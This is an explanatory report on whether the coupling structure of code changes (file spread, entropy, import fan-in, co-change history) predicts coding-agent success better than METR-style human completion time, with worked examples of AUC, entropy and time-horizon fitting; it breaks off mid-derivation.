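# Predicting which engineering tasks coding agents can complete from the coupling structure of code

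## The question and the background it needs

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to carry out a software task. People who forecast how much such agents will do without supervision usually rank the difficulty of tasks by how long a skilled person would take. They could also rank it by how many places in the code a change touches and how much of the rest of the program depends on those places.

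Two changes to the same program show how these rankings can differ. In the first, a programmer writes a function that finds a short delivery route through a list of addresses. The function sits in a single file, and nothing else has to change. In the second, the programmer renames a setting from "timeout" to "request_timeout_ms" and switches its unit from seconds to milliseconds. Six modules read that setting, a configuration file supplies its value, and several tests rely on it, so all of them have to match. If a skilled person needs an hour for each change, is an agent equally likely to finish both?

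A ranking by human time puts the two tasks level, but they may not be equally hard for a coding agent. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit can look right in its own file and still break the program, because it has to match facts stored in other files and the agent has no list of them. But the rename could also be the easier task for an agent, because a text search finds every literal use of the old name almost instantly, leaving only the few places it misses, such as a module that still passes a value in seconds. So it isn't obvious which task should be harder for an agent.

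Some evidence suggests that agents struggle with wide changes. In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real tasks that need coordinated edits in more than one codebase. Seven agent configurations fully completed between 10.83% and 42.50% of them. In the failures, agents overlooked necessary changes, noticed them but left them unfinished, or edited the right codebases without fully meeting the request. These rates don't establish that width caused the failures, because wide tasks may also be longer.

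### How a repository task works

A repository is the folder that holds a program's files and their history. The history consists of commits, which each record what changed in which files, so anyone can restore the code to its state at a given commit. In Python, the language of most benchmarks in this field, a module is roughly one file of code, and an import is a line that makes one module's code available in another. Outsiders report bugs and request features in issues. Developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers merge or reject.

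Most test tasks for coding agents follow a method that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. They gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the developers' change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. For a later subset of 500, SWE-bench Verified, human engineers removed vague issues and tests that were too restrictive (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026).

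An attempt at such a task runs as follows.

1. The agent receives the repository as it stood just before the developers' change (the base commit) and the text of the issue.
2. The model works through a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, manages what it has in view and runs the loop. It searches, reads, edits and runs commands.
3. When the loop ends, the difference between the edited code and the base commit is the agent's patch.
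4. The benchmark's own software applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some check the requested behaviour, and others (a median of 51 per task in SWE-bench) check that what worked before still works.
5. If all of these tests pass, the task counts as resolved.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) stresses that "resolved" means only that the benchmark accepts the run, and that a maintainer might still reject the patch.

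Researchers usually measure a task's structure from the gold patch, the developers' original change. The gold patch is one of many correct solutions. Shayanfar and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.6 passed the tests, its patches tended to be larger than the gold patch on one benchmark and smaller on another. Gold patches in SWE-bench are small, editing on average 1.7 files, 3 functions and 32.8 lines in codebases that average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The widest edits 31 files, but most edit only one, so the rename in the example above would be unusually wide for this benchmark. A benchmark like this gives fairly little data on wide changes, for which structure should matter most.

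### Two ways of ranking tasks

Human time has become the standard measure largely because of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks that took from seconds to many hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names took seconds, while speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-processor code took eight hours. From these times they derived a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. The measure is attractive because everyone understands hours, they apply to any task a person can do, and a trend in hours can be extended into the future.

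Forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizons, and their forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own internal work, both at 80% success, and attributes the gap to real work being messier. Whether that explanation is right remains open. METR still reports horizons, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated them in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new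 task set includes longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's own data provide the best reason to look for a predictor besides human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time alone determined success, the agent would have completed each task in roughly half of its runs. Some stable property of the tasks evidently determines the outcome. Differences in human time may contribute, since the range spans a factor of two and the timings are noisy, but they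 seem unlikely to account for so clean a split.

Structural predictors are one candidate for the missing property. They measure how widely a change is spread, how many other modules import the code it touches, how often its files have changed together in past commits, or how large the repository is. A program can compute them from the gold patch and the version history, so nobody has to hire engineers and time them. But the gold patch exists only once someone has made the change. For a new request, a forecaster would have to estimate where the edits will fall, and Shayanfar and colleagues did not evaluate that step.

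The choice of measure matters to forecasters because a horizon describes performance on a particular mix of tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified. If agents improve steadily at long tasks of that kind but much more slowly at changes that affect many parts of a large program, the horizon would keep rising on trend, while a company that mostly makes changes like the rename would benefit far less. If structure turns out not to matter, this worry goes away, and forecasters can use human time to predict performance on a different mix of tasks with less correction.

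### What "structure predicts success" can mean

The phrase covers three different claims, and they need different evidence.

1. Structure predicts success at all. Agents fail more often on changes that are widely spread, or that touch code on which much else depends.
2. Structure predicts success better than human time does. Given both measures on the same tasks, a ranking by structure sorts successes from failures more accurately.
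3. Structure adds information once human time is known. Among tasks that take people equally long, it still separates those an agent finishes from those it doesn't.

Gold patches and test results are enough to show whether structure predicts an agent's failures. But structure could predict them only because it is a rough proxy for how long a task takes people, since changes spread across more of the code generally take longer.

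To show that coupling structure predicts agent success better than human completion time does, a study needs both measures for the same tasks, and the result will depend on how accurately each is measured. An exact count of spread by a program might predict success better than an annotator's estimate of the hours a task takes, but worse than the time people actually took when timed.

A forecaster could most directly use the claim that structure adds information to human time. This claim is weaker than the claim that structure predicts better than human time. If structure truly predicts better, and the analysis has made the best possible use of the hours, then structure must contain information that the hours lack. But structure can add information even where it predicts worse on its own.

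The condition "the best possible use" matters because an extra predictor could otherwise look useful merely by correcting errors in how a model uses human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model that assumes a straight line throughout would get difficulty wrong in the 2-to-30-minute range.

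### How to judge a predictor

The most common score in this literature is the AUC ("area under the curve"). *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) explains it intuitively as the probability that, given one successful run and one failed run picked at random, the predictor rated the successful one as more likely to succeed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The following invented example has five tasks and a predictor that rates changes to fewer files as easier.

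| Task | Files changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | success |
| B | 2 | success |
| C | 3 | failure |
| D | 4 | success |
| E | 6 | failure |

Pairing each of the three successes with each of the two failures gives six pairs. The predictor ranks five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. It gets the other pair wrong because it rates C as easier than D, although the agent failed C and finished D. If all five tasks took a person exactly an hour, human time would tie in every pair. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC for human time would be 0.5.

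The choice of tasks skews that comparison. If the tasks had ranged from three seconds to eight hours, human completion time would probably have scored well. An AUC depends on both the predictor and the set of tasks, so scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

When a study pools runs from many agents, a predictor can score well by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones, so an AUC of 0.5 is not always the score to beat. Ge and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the task and predicts each agent's average success rate. It reached an AUC of 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified.

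AUC measures only how well a predictor ranks successes above failures. A predictor that gave every success a 90% chance and every failure an 80% chance would have a perfect AUC but would still be badly wrong about the failures, because it isn't calibrated. When a calibrated predictor gives tasks a 70% chance, the agent completes about 70% of them. Forecasters need calibration as well as correct ranking, since a time horizon is itself a claim about a probability. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

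In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) present a model that uses features of the gold patch, the repository and the request to predict whether an agent will solve a task in at least one of several runs. The agent solved 67.5% of tasks by that measure. Predicting a 67.5% chance of success for every task gives a Brier score of 0.219. Their model lowered the score to 0.129 and had an AUC of 0.863.

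Scores like these are meaningful only on held-out data, meaning cases not used to fit the predictor, because a flexible model can memorise the answers to the cases it was fitted on. What a study can show also depends on which cases it holds out. Al-Haque and Johnson fitted their model on 36,615 tasks and tested it on 9,154 others, but they split the data by task, not by repository. Their 1,553 repositories average about 29 tasks each, so most test tasks probably come from repositories that also appear in the training data. Features such as the number of files in a repository could then partly serve to identify the repository, and the model could predict failure because the agent tended to fail on other tasks there. The test therefore supports predictions about new tasks in repositories already in the training data, but is weaker evidence about tasks in new repositories.

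Holding out a whole benchmark is a harder test. The best predictor that Ge and colleagues built reached an AUC of 0.763 on SWE-bench Pro when it could learn from other tasks in that benchmark, and the best reached 0.696 when the benchmark was withheld entirely. The baseline without task information also fell, from 0.656 to 0.571. The margin over the baseline therefore did not shrink, and much of the drop seems to come from greater uncertainty about the agents.

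Even if a predictor passes every such test, the property it uses may not cause agents to fail. Wide changes may also come with vaguer requests or occur in larger, less familiar repositories, and any of these could cause the failure. Shayanfar and colleagues therefore don't treat the associations in their 14,922 runs as causal. Ge and colleagues say their experiments can't establish causes, and suggest constructing tasks that differ in only one respect. Mohammadi and colleagues came closer to this by supplying or withholding particular facts and observing the effect on the agent's work.

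A correlation is enough for forecasting as long as it holds, but it is hard to tell how long that will be when the evidence comes from a single agent. Al-Haque and Johnson used one model in one scaffold. They note that repository size may predict failure partly because of how that agent looks for files, and an agent that searched differently might be less sensitive to size.

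## How spread, coupling and co-change are measured

Testing code structure against human time requires measuring that structure. Researchers have used more than a dozen measures, which can give conflicting results for the same patch. For example, a hypothetical patch changes 100 lines in three files to let customers of an online shop cancel part of an order.

| File | Lines added or deleted | Hunks | Modules that import it |
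|---|---|---|---|
| A: shop/orders/checkout.py | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| B: shop/payments/refunds.py | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| C: shop/settings.py | 10 | 1 | 18 |

In file C, the patch changes the function that loads the shop's settings so that it also reads a cancellation deadline. The repository has 128 files in 30 directories, 500 imports between its own modules, and 400 commits.

### Spread

The simplest measures of spread are counts. The patch touches three files in three directories and has six hunks (separate blocks of changed lines). But a hunk can be anything from a corrected comma to a rewritten function, and a tool that reformats a file can produce dozens of hunks that nobody had to think about. Al-Haque and Johnson also measured the number of hunks per changed file, which is 2 here, and the average number of unchanged lines between consecutive hunks. This average distinguishes four hunks inside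 one function from four scattered through a long file.

The number of directories a patch touches depends on the level at which they are counted. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) counted both directories and "subsystems", meaning top-level directories. The patch touches only one subsystem by that definition, because all three files are under "shop", even if different teams maintain orders and payments.

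Counts also ignore how evenly a patch divides its edits. A patch with 98 changed lines in one file and a single line in each of two others touches three files as well, though nearly all of the work is in one place. Entropy, a measure from information theory, separates the two cases. Suppose someone picks one of the 100 changed lines at random and asks which file it came from. Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is. If $p_k$ is the share of changed lines that fall in file $k$, and the patch touches $n$ files, then

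$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three entropy terms are 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332, which add up to 1.295 bits. The lopsided patch has an entropy of 0.16 bits.

The maximum entropy for $n$ files is $\log_2 n$, which a patch reaches when it changes every file equally. Shayanfar and colleagues divide by this maximum to put patches with different numbers of files on a scale from 0 to 1, and they give single-file patches a score of 0. For three files the maximum is 1.585 bits, so the example patch has a normalized entropy of 1.295/1.585, or 0.82.

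With this normalization, a patch that edits two files evenly scores 1, and so does a patch that edits ten files evenly. A wider patch can even score lower than a narrower one. The example patch changes three files and scores 0.82, but it would score 1 if it changed 50 lines in each of two files. Normalized entropy is therefore meaningful only alongside the file count. Shayanfar and colleagues left entropy out when they combined their spread measures into a single score, because most patches in two of their benchmarks edit one file, and single-file patches all score 0.

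Hassan (2009) introduced the idea of applying entropy to code changes in *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes*, but normalized it differently. Hassan divided by the logarithm of the number of files in the whole system, or of the number that developers had modified recently. With 128 files in the system, the maximum is 7 bits, and the example patch scores 0.19 instead of 0.82. On this scale, two evenly edited files score 0.14 and ten score 0.47, so wider patches score higher, but the same patch scores lower in a larger repository. Two papers that both report "normalized entropy" can therefore rank the same patches differently.

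Hassan calculated entropy over all the feature work in a period, such as a burst of commits with no pause longer than an hour, rather than for single patches. Hassan reasoned that a developer who had to change a dozen files to add a feature may not recall half of them afterwards, and that colleagues will find it even harder to keep track. It is an open question whether this applies to an agent that can search the whole repository again at any moment.

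Entropy takes no account of where the files are. For this, Shayanfar and colleagues use a directory radius, the share of the repository's directories that lie on the path to some changed file:

$$R = \frac{\text{directories on the path to any changed file}}{\text{directories in the repository}}$$

File A lies under "shop" and "shop/orders", file B under "shop" and "shop/payments", and file C under "shop". Together they lie under three different directories out of 30, so the radius is 0.10. Despite its name, the radius is a proportion of directories, not a distance. If the project kept file A two folders deeper, the radius would rise to 5/30, or 0.17, although a programmer wouldn't consider the patch any wider.

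Many of these measures carry largely the same information. Al-Haque and Johnson removed any feature if the other features together explained more than about 90% of its variation, which eliminated both the file count and the entropy. Kamei and colleagues found that the file and directory counts were so strongly correlated that they kept only the file count. So if a study finds that hunks per file predict failure and doesn't mention entropy, that isn't evidence against entropy, because the two may have carried the same information.

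### Coupling

Coupling describes how the lines changed by a patch are tied to the rest of the program, whereas spread concerns the changed lines themselves. The term goes back to *Structured design*, in which Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) defined coupling as "the measure of the strength of association established by a connection" between modules. They wanted programmers to understand and change one part of a program without studying the others. They warned that strong coupling could cause ripple effects, in which a change in one module causes an error in another and the repair causes new errors elsewhere.

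In their account, the strength of a connection depends on how complicated it is, whether it refers to a module as a whole or to something inside it, and what passes through it. Passing data couples two modules less than passing a switch that controls what the other module does. Because several factors matter at once, they thought it difficult to devise a simple index of coupling.

They did give a formula for modules that share variables. If there are $M$ modules and $N$ shared variables, a change or an error can travel along $N \times M \times (M-1)$ paths, since every module can affect every other through every variable. Three modules that share 25 variables have 150 such paths. This is a worst case, because it includes modules that never use a given variable, but it shows why a shared settings file can matter more than its length suggests.

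Current studies mostly use a simpler measure, the import graph, in which each module is a point and each import is an arrow from one module to another. A module's fan-in is the number of modules that import it, and its fan-out is the number it imports. To get one figure for a patch, Shayanfar and colleagues add up the fan-in of the modules it modifies and divide by the total for the repository:

$$\text{fan-in share} = \frac{\text{imports received by the modified modules}}{\text{imports received by all modules}}$$

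The three files in the example receive 4, 3 and 18 imports, a total of 25 out of 500, or 5%. The fan-out share is calculated the same way from outgoing imports. If the three files import 15 others between them, it is 3%.

An import counts as one whether a module calls a single well-documented function or relies on another module's internals. The import graph therefore leaves out nearly everything that Stevens and colleagues thought determined the strength of coupling. A high fan-in share also doesn't show that any importing module has to change when the module it imports changes. If 18 modules use a function, a programmer can rewrite the inside of it without affecting any of them, or add a required argument and break them all. The fan-in share is 5% in both cases.

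The formula can understate dependence when a patch changes settings, because Shayanfar and colleagues count a module only if the patch modifies a function or method in it. In the example, the patch modifies a function in file C. If it had only added a constant to that file, the formula would have left file C out and the fan-in share would have fallen from 5% to 1.4%, even though the same 18 modules import the file. The formula could also leave out the file with the renamed setting from the opening of this subject, even though everything depends on that file.

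Dividing by the repository's total creates a different problem, because the result shrinks as the repository grows. In a repository with 50,000 imports, the same three modules would have a fan-in share of 0.05%, yet a mistake in them could break just as many importers. The directory radius shrinks in the same way. If agents do worse in large repositories, these measures could miss part of that difficulty, so a study should report the raw counts or the repository's size beside them.

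### Change history

Version history contains a different kind of evidence, since it records what programmers have actually changed. The simplest measure is recent change frequency, the share of recent commits that touched at least one file in the patch. Shayanfar and colleagues look back 180 days from the base commit:

$$\text{recent change frequency} = \frac{\text{commits in the window that touched any file in the patch}}{\text{all commits in the window}}$$

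If 30 of the last 200 commits touched file A, B or C, the value is 15%. Each of those 30 commits counts once, no matter how many of the three files it touched or how much it changed in them. A high value means that people have changed these files often, which could be because the code is fragile or just because the project is adding features to it.

Adding a file to a patch can never lower its recent change frequency, directory radius or either import share, so all four tend to rise with the number of files. Unless an analysis compares patches with the same number of files, it may therefore find that agents fail more often on "central" or "frequently changed" code partly because those patches contain more files.

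Co-change describes which files change together. In *Detection of Logical Coupling Based on Product Release History* (1998), Gall, Hajek and Jazayeri looked for it in 20 releases of the software for a telephone switch, which had more than 10 million lines of code. They listed the releases in which each of its roughly 2,000 programs had changed, then searched for programs whose lists shared a sequence. Two programs that changed in the same nine releases were probably related, while a shorter match, such as releases 1, 2 and 4, might be a coincidence. They called this relationship logical coupling, and they wanted to detect it because some dependencies appear in neither the code nor the documentation, and an engineer "just knows" that a certain change requires editing a certain set of modules.

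Gall and colleagues checked couplings suggested by shared timing against the change reports, in which developers had noted why they made each change. They treated a coupling as real if the reports had something significant in common, such as the same bug number. They also found bugs that developers had fixed in one release and had to fix again a few releases later in other parts of the system, when the fixes should have been made together.

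Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues (2004), in *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes*, turned co-change into advice for programmers. Their tool, ROSE, worked like an online bookshop that recommends what other customers bought: programmers who changed this function also changed that one. Each rule has a support, the number of past commits in which both items changed, and a confidence, which for files A and B is

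$$\text{confidence}(A \Rightarrow B) = \frac{\text{commits that touched both A and B}}{\text{commits that touched A}}$$

Suppose 40 commits in the shop's history touched file A, and 24 of those also touched file B. The rule "if A changes, B changes" has a support of 24 and a confidence of 24/40, or 0.6. Confidence depends on the rule's direction, so if 30 commits in total touched file B, the reverse rule has a confidence of 24/30, or 0.8.

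If an agent attempting the task edits files A and C but not B, a checker with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would warn that B is missing. ROSE would have suggested B during the work, but to avoid false alarms it interrupted programmers with a warning only when confidence exceeded 0.9.

A confidence of 0.6 means little unless we know how often B changes overall. File B appears in 30 of the 400 commits, or 7.5%, so a commit that touches A is eight times as likely to touch B as a commit picked at random. If B were instead a list of version numbers that 60% of all commits update, a commit that touches A would be no more likely to touch B than a random one. Support matters too, because if A has changed in only one commit and B changed with it, the confidence is 1.

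Zimmermann and colleagues tested ROSE on 10,761 changes in eight open-source projects, using only the history before each change. Given one changed file, the tool found 26% of the other files the programmer had changed with it, and at least one of its top three suggestions was right 70% of the time. When they removed one file from each change, ROSE warned about the missing file in only 7% of cases. About two thirds of the files it named were correct, and it raised a false alarm on fewer than 3% of complete changes.

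A strong co-change rule deserves attention, but a patch may still be incomplete when no such rule exists. ROSE's results also varied by project. It caught 29% of the missing files for GCC, a mature compiler, and 1% for jEdit, a text editor whose developers kept adding features, and new code has no change history to learn from.

### What the measures predicted about human errors

Researchers developed most of these history measures to predict where programmers would introduce bugs, with considerable success. Graves, Karr and colleagues used a system's change history up to March 1994 to predict the faults that appeared over the next two years. A module's length in lines didn't improve the predictions once they accounted for how many times it had changed. In *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues used bursts of repeated changes to identify fault-prone components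 in Windows Vista. Well over 90% of the components they flagged were fault-prone (precision), and they flagged well over 90% of the fault-prone components (recall).

Hassan asked whether it matters how scattered code changes are, as well as how often they happen. Hassan gave each file in six open-source projects a score based on the bursts of work in which it had changed. The score grew with each burst's entropy, a measure of how scattered the changes were, and gave less weight to older bursts. Hassan used the scores from the second and third years of each project to predict how many bug fixes each subsystem would need in the fourth and fifth. The prediction error was 18% to 42% lower than with a simple count of past changes. Part of that gain may come from discounting old changes, since the simple count weighted all changes equally. Without the discount, the error was 13% to 37% lower than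 with the simple count in five of the projects and no lower in the sixth. Hassan didn't claim that scattered work causes faults, since tangled code also forces programmers to scatter their changes.

Kamei and colleagues provide the closest parallel to agent tasks because they made predictions for single changes. They gathered more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. For most projects, they marked a change as faulty if a later bug fix altered lines from that change. Their model used up to 14 features of the change, its history and its author. It classified 68% of changes correctly and caught 64% of the faulty ones, but only about a third of the changes it flagged were faulty. In the open-source projects, changes to more files carried more risk, in a model that also included measures of size. This supports the common view in the field that how scattered a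 change is matters more than how large it is. Al-Haque and Johnson cite this view as a reason for their choice of features.

In the commercial projects, scattered changes were also riskier when Kamei and colleagues predicted only whether a change was faulty. But when they predicted faults per changed line, using lines as a stand-in for review effort, scattered changes had lower risk. This is probably because scattered changes are larger, so their extra risk is spread over many more lines. The reversal matters for whether structure can improve predictions based on human time, because a measure of scatter can predict errors well and still lose its value, or change sign, once the analysis accounts for effort. However, changed lines are a poor substitute for hours, so the result doesn't show what would happen with real timings.

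Spread also depends partly on the program, not just on the request. Eick and colleagues (2001), in *Does Code Decay*, found that the span of changes in a large system grew over the years. The same request may therefore need a wider patch in an old program than when the program was new.

These findings need to be tested on agents before they are applied to them. The human studies counted bugs found later in changes that developers had already accepted, whereas a benchmark trial counts as a failure if the agent's patch fails a test. People also forget things that an agent can look up again, and agents may overlook things that a colleague would have mentioned. However, Shayanfar and colleagues found that agents' successful runs tend to involve less spread and less central code, so the effect appears to be in the same direction.

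### Where the measures disagree

In the example patch, file C has only a tenth of the changed lines but 18 of the 25 imports. A forecaster who uses entropy would therefore worry about different parts of the patch than one who uses fan-in.

Imports and co-change differ more fundamentally, because each can indicate a dependence that the other doesn't. The shop's repository could contain all of the following pairs.

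| Pair of files | Import between them? | Change together? | Real dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings loader and the text file that holds the values | No | Often | Yes |
| The checkout code and a test that runs the shop as a separate program | No | Often | Yes |
| The refund code and a manual page that must match it under the project's written rules | No | When people follow the rules | Yes |
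| The checkout code and a date module that has worked for years | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Two unrelated files that one developer always commits on Fridays | No | Often | No |

Such links are common in real projects. Zimmermann and colleagues found a C file and a Python file, one holding an interface and the other its implementation, that had changed together in 10 commits, with a confidence of 0.91. In the database PostgreSQL, all 11 times developers changed the manual pages for creating and removing a user, they also changed the pages for creating and removing a database. These pages are prose, so no analysis of imports could connect them. The coupled-fact graph that Mohammadi and colleagues use is one attempt to record such links directly.

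Co-change has the opposite weakness, since it also counts files that developers edit together out of habit. A developer who updates the copyright notice in every file makes all of them appear coupled. Hassan removed such housekeeping commits, and Zimmermann and colleagues ignored any change that affected more than 30 items, mainly because merging a branch can bundle months of unrelated work into one entry. Such a cut-off also discards some changes that really were wide, which are of most interest here. Teams that combine each pull request into a single commit will show more co-change than teams that commit each small step, even if their programs are identical.

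History can also understate dependence. Of the 16 commits that changed file A but not B, some did not require a change to B, but in others the programmer may have forgotten to make one. Each such oversight lowers the confidence of the rule that would have caught it. The bugs that Gall and colleagues saw return in later releases would leave the same misleading record.

It is unclear whether frequent co-change should predict an agent's success or its failure. Two files that nearly always change together are strongly coupled, which might make a task harder. But the agent can read the same history and use a reliable pattern to work out where to look. The hardest patch may be one that changes files which have never changed together before. Neither of the large studies of agents described so far can settle this, because Shayanfar and colleagues measured how often files had changed recently but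 not which ones had changed together, and Al-Haque and Johnson used neither imports nor version history.

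## Human completion time as a predictor of agent success

Human completion time already predicts agents' success fairly well on METR's tasks, so a measure of spread, coupling or co-change is worth adding to a forecast only if it makes the forecast more accurate than human time alone would. How much it could help depends on how closely success follows human time and how accurate those times are.

### How METR turns hours into a horizon

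METR estimates a time horizon in five steps.

1. It assembles tasks that a program can score. The suite behind most of its 2026 figures has 228. As METR explained in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. Another 5 are machine learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, and 66 are single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds.
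2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks while a clock runs. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent.
3. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4 hours. The ordinary average would be 5 hours.
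4. It runs each agent on each task several times, usually six or eight, and records every run as a success or a failure.
5. It fits a curve to each agent's results and finds the human time at which the curve predicts 50% success.

The curve works with odds. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, its odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and METR assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

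$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the human time in minutes, $a$ reflects how capable the agent is, and $b$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. At 50% success the log-odds are 0, so $\log_2 t = a/b$ and the time horizon is $2^{a/b}$ minutes.

For a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and $b = 0.6$, a one-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the success rate is about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the rate is about 23%. The agent's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about that size for real models.

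The slope $b$ measures how strongly success depends on human time. If $b$ were zero, human time would not predict success at all, and if it were very large, the agent would complete every task shorter than its horizon and fail every longer one. With a moderate slope, how well human time ranks tasks depends heavily on the range of task lengths. Suppose half of a suite's tasks take two hours and the other half take eight. The invented agent completes 65% of the two-hour tasks and 35% of the eight-hour tasks, which gives human time an AUC of 0.65. If the tasks instead took 15 minutes and 64 hours, the same curve would give an AUC of 0.92. METR's suite runs from one second to about 30 hours, which makes human time look like a better predictor than it would on a set of ordinary pull requests that all take an afternoon.

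### What the latest measurements show

Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and Kwa and colleagues thought the pace might have increased in 2024. By early 2026, it clearly looked faster. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon made Cotra's forecast look too low, came out only two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this task suite unreliable.

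The interval is so wide because the suite has few very long tasks and none over 30 hours. With little data at that end, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, when METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. In the real data, occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

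The choice of tasks in the suite matters even more. When METR excluded its published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench code-optimisation problems, on which this model does particularly well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. A few tasks of one kind can therefore move a horizon by hours, which is a reason to examine what the tasks have in common besides length.

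METR's November 2026 update tries to address the shortage of long tasks. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months and says growth is still exponential for some capabilities.

The same update includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. When asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The need for judgement may therefore be another factor that human completion time doesn't capture, and it is unrelated to how code is connected.

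### How closely success follows the hours

The most careful test of human time as a predictor is the reanalysis by Fithian and Drew Nguyen. They conclude that human time strongly predicts success over METR's suite as a whole, but they also found that success rates are flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A horizon that grows from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than one that grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

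To check that the flat stretch wasn't an accident of the data they fitted, Nguyen and Fithian split the suite's 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. A family is a set of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, so this is harder than predicting one crossword from another. Their model, which replaced METR's straight line with a curve, did better than the better of METR's two straight-line versions on all 12 of their scores.

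The gain came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the bent and straight curves nearly coincide, so the straight line works nearly as well for forecasting today's agents, at least up to the task lengths the suite covers. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond that, and Nguyen and Fithian think another flat or unusually steep stretch is quite plausible.

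METR ran a similar test in March, leaving out one family at a time. Predictions were most accurate when all agents shared a single slope $b$, and giving each agent its own slope made them slightly worse. Either success falls with human time at about the same rate for every agent, or the suite is too small to show differences.

Human completion time often predicts agent success less well outside METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time correlated only weakly with success when METR tried its method on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found it a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The most relevant example for coding is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. In a January 2026 note on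 the limits of time horizons, METR could not explain this result. Clients may pay for urgency or set fees badly, so price can differ from hours, but the result suggests that hours may predict success less well on real software jobs than on METR's tasks.

### What the hours leave unexplained

Repeated runs of the same task provide evidence that something other than human time determines success. Each agent attempts a task several times. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if only human time and luck mattered, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon are thus typical of the 26 AIs in the data.

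When an AI consistently fails a task, the task may be harder for every AI than its human completion time suggests, or that particular AI may have trouble with it. Nguyen and Fithian separate these explanations with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty. It assigns low difficulty to a task that nearly every AI passes and high difficulty to one that only the strongest pass. This difficulty is called latent because it is inferred from which AIs solved the task, not from any description of it.

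In their model, the chance that AI $j$ succeeds at task $i$ depends on the AI's ability $\alpha_j$ and the task's latent difficulty $\theta_i$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i$$

They then break the latent difficulty into three parts:

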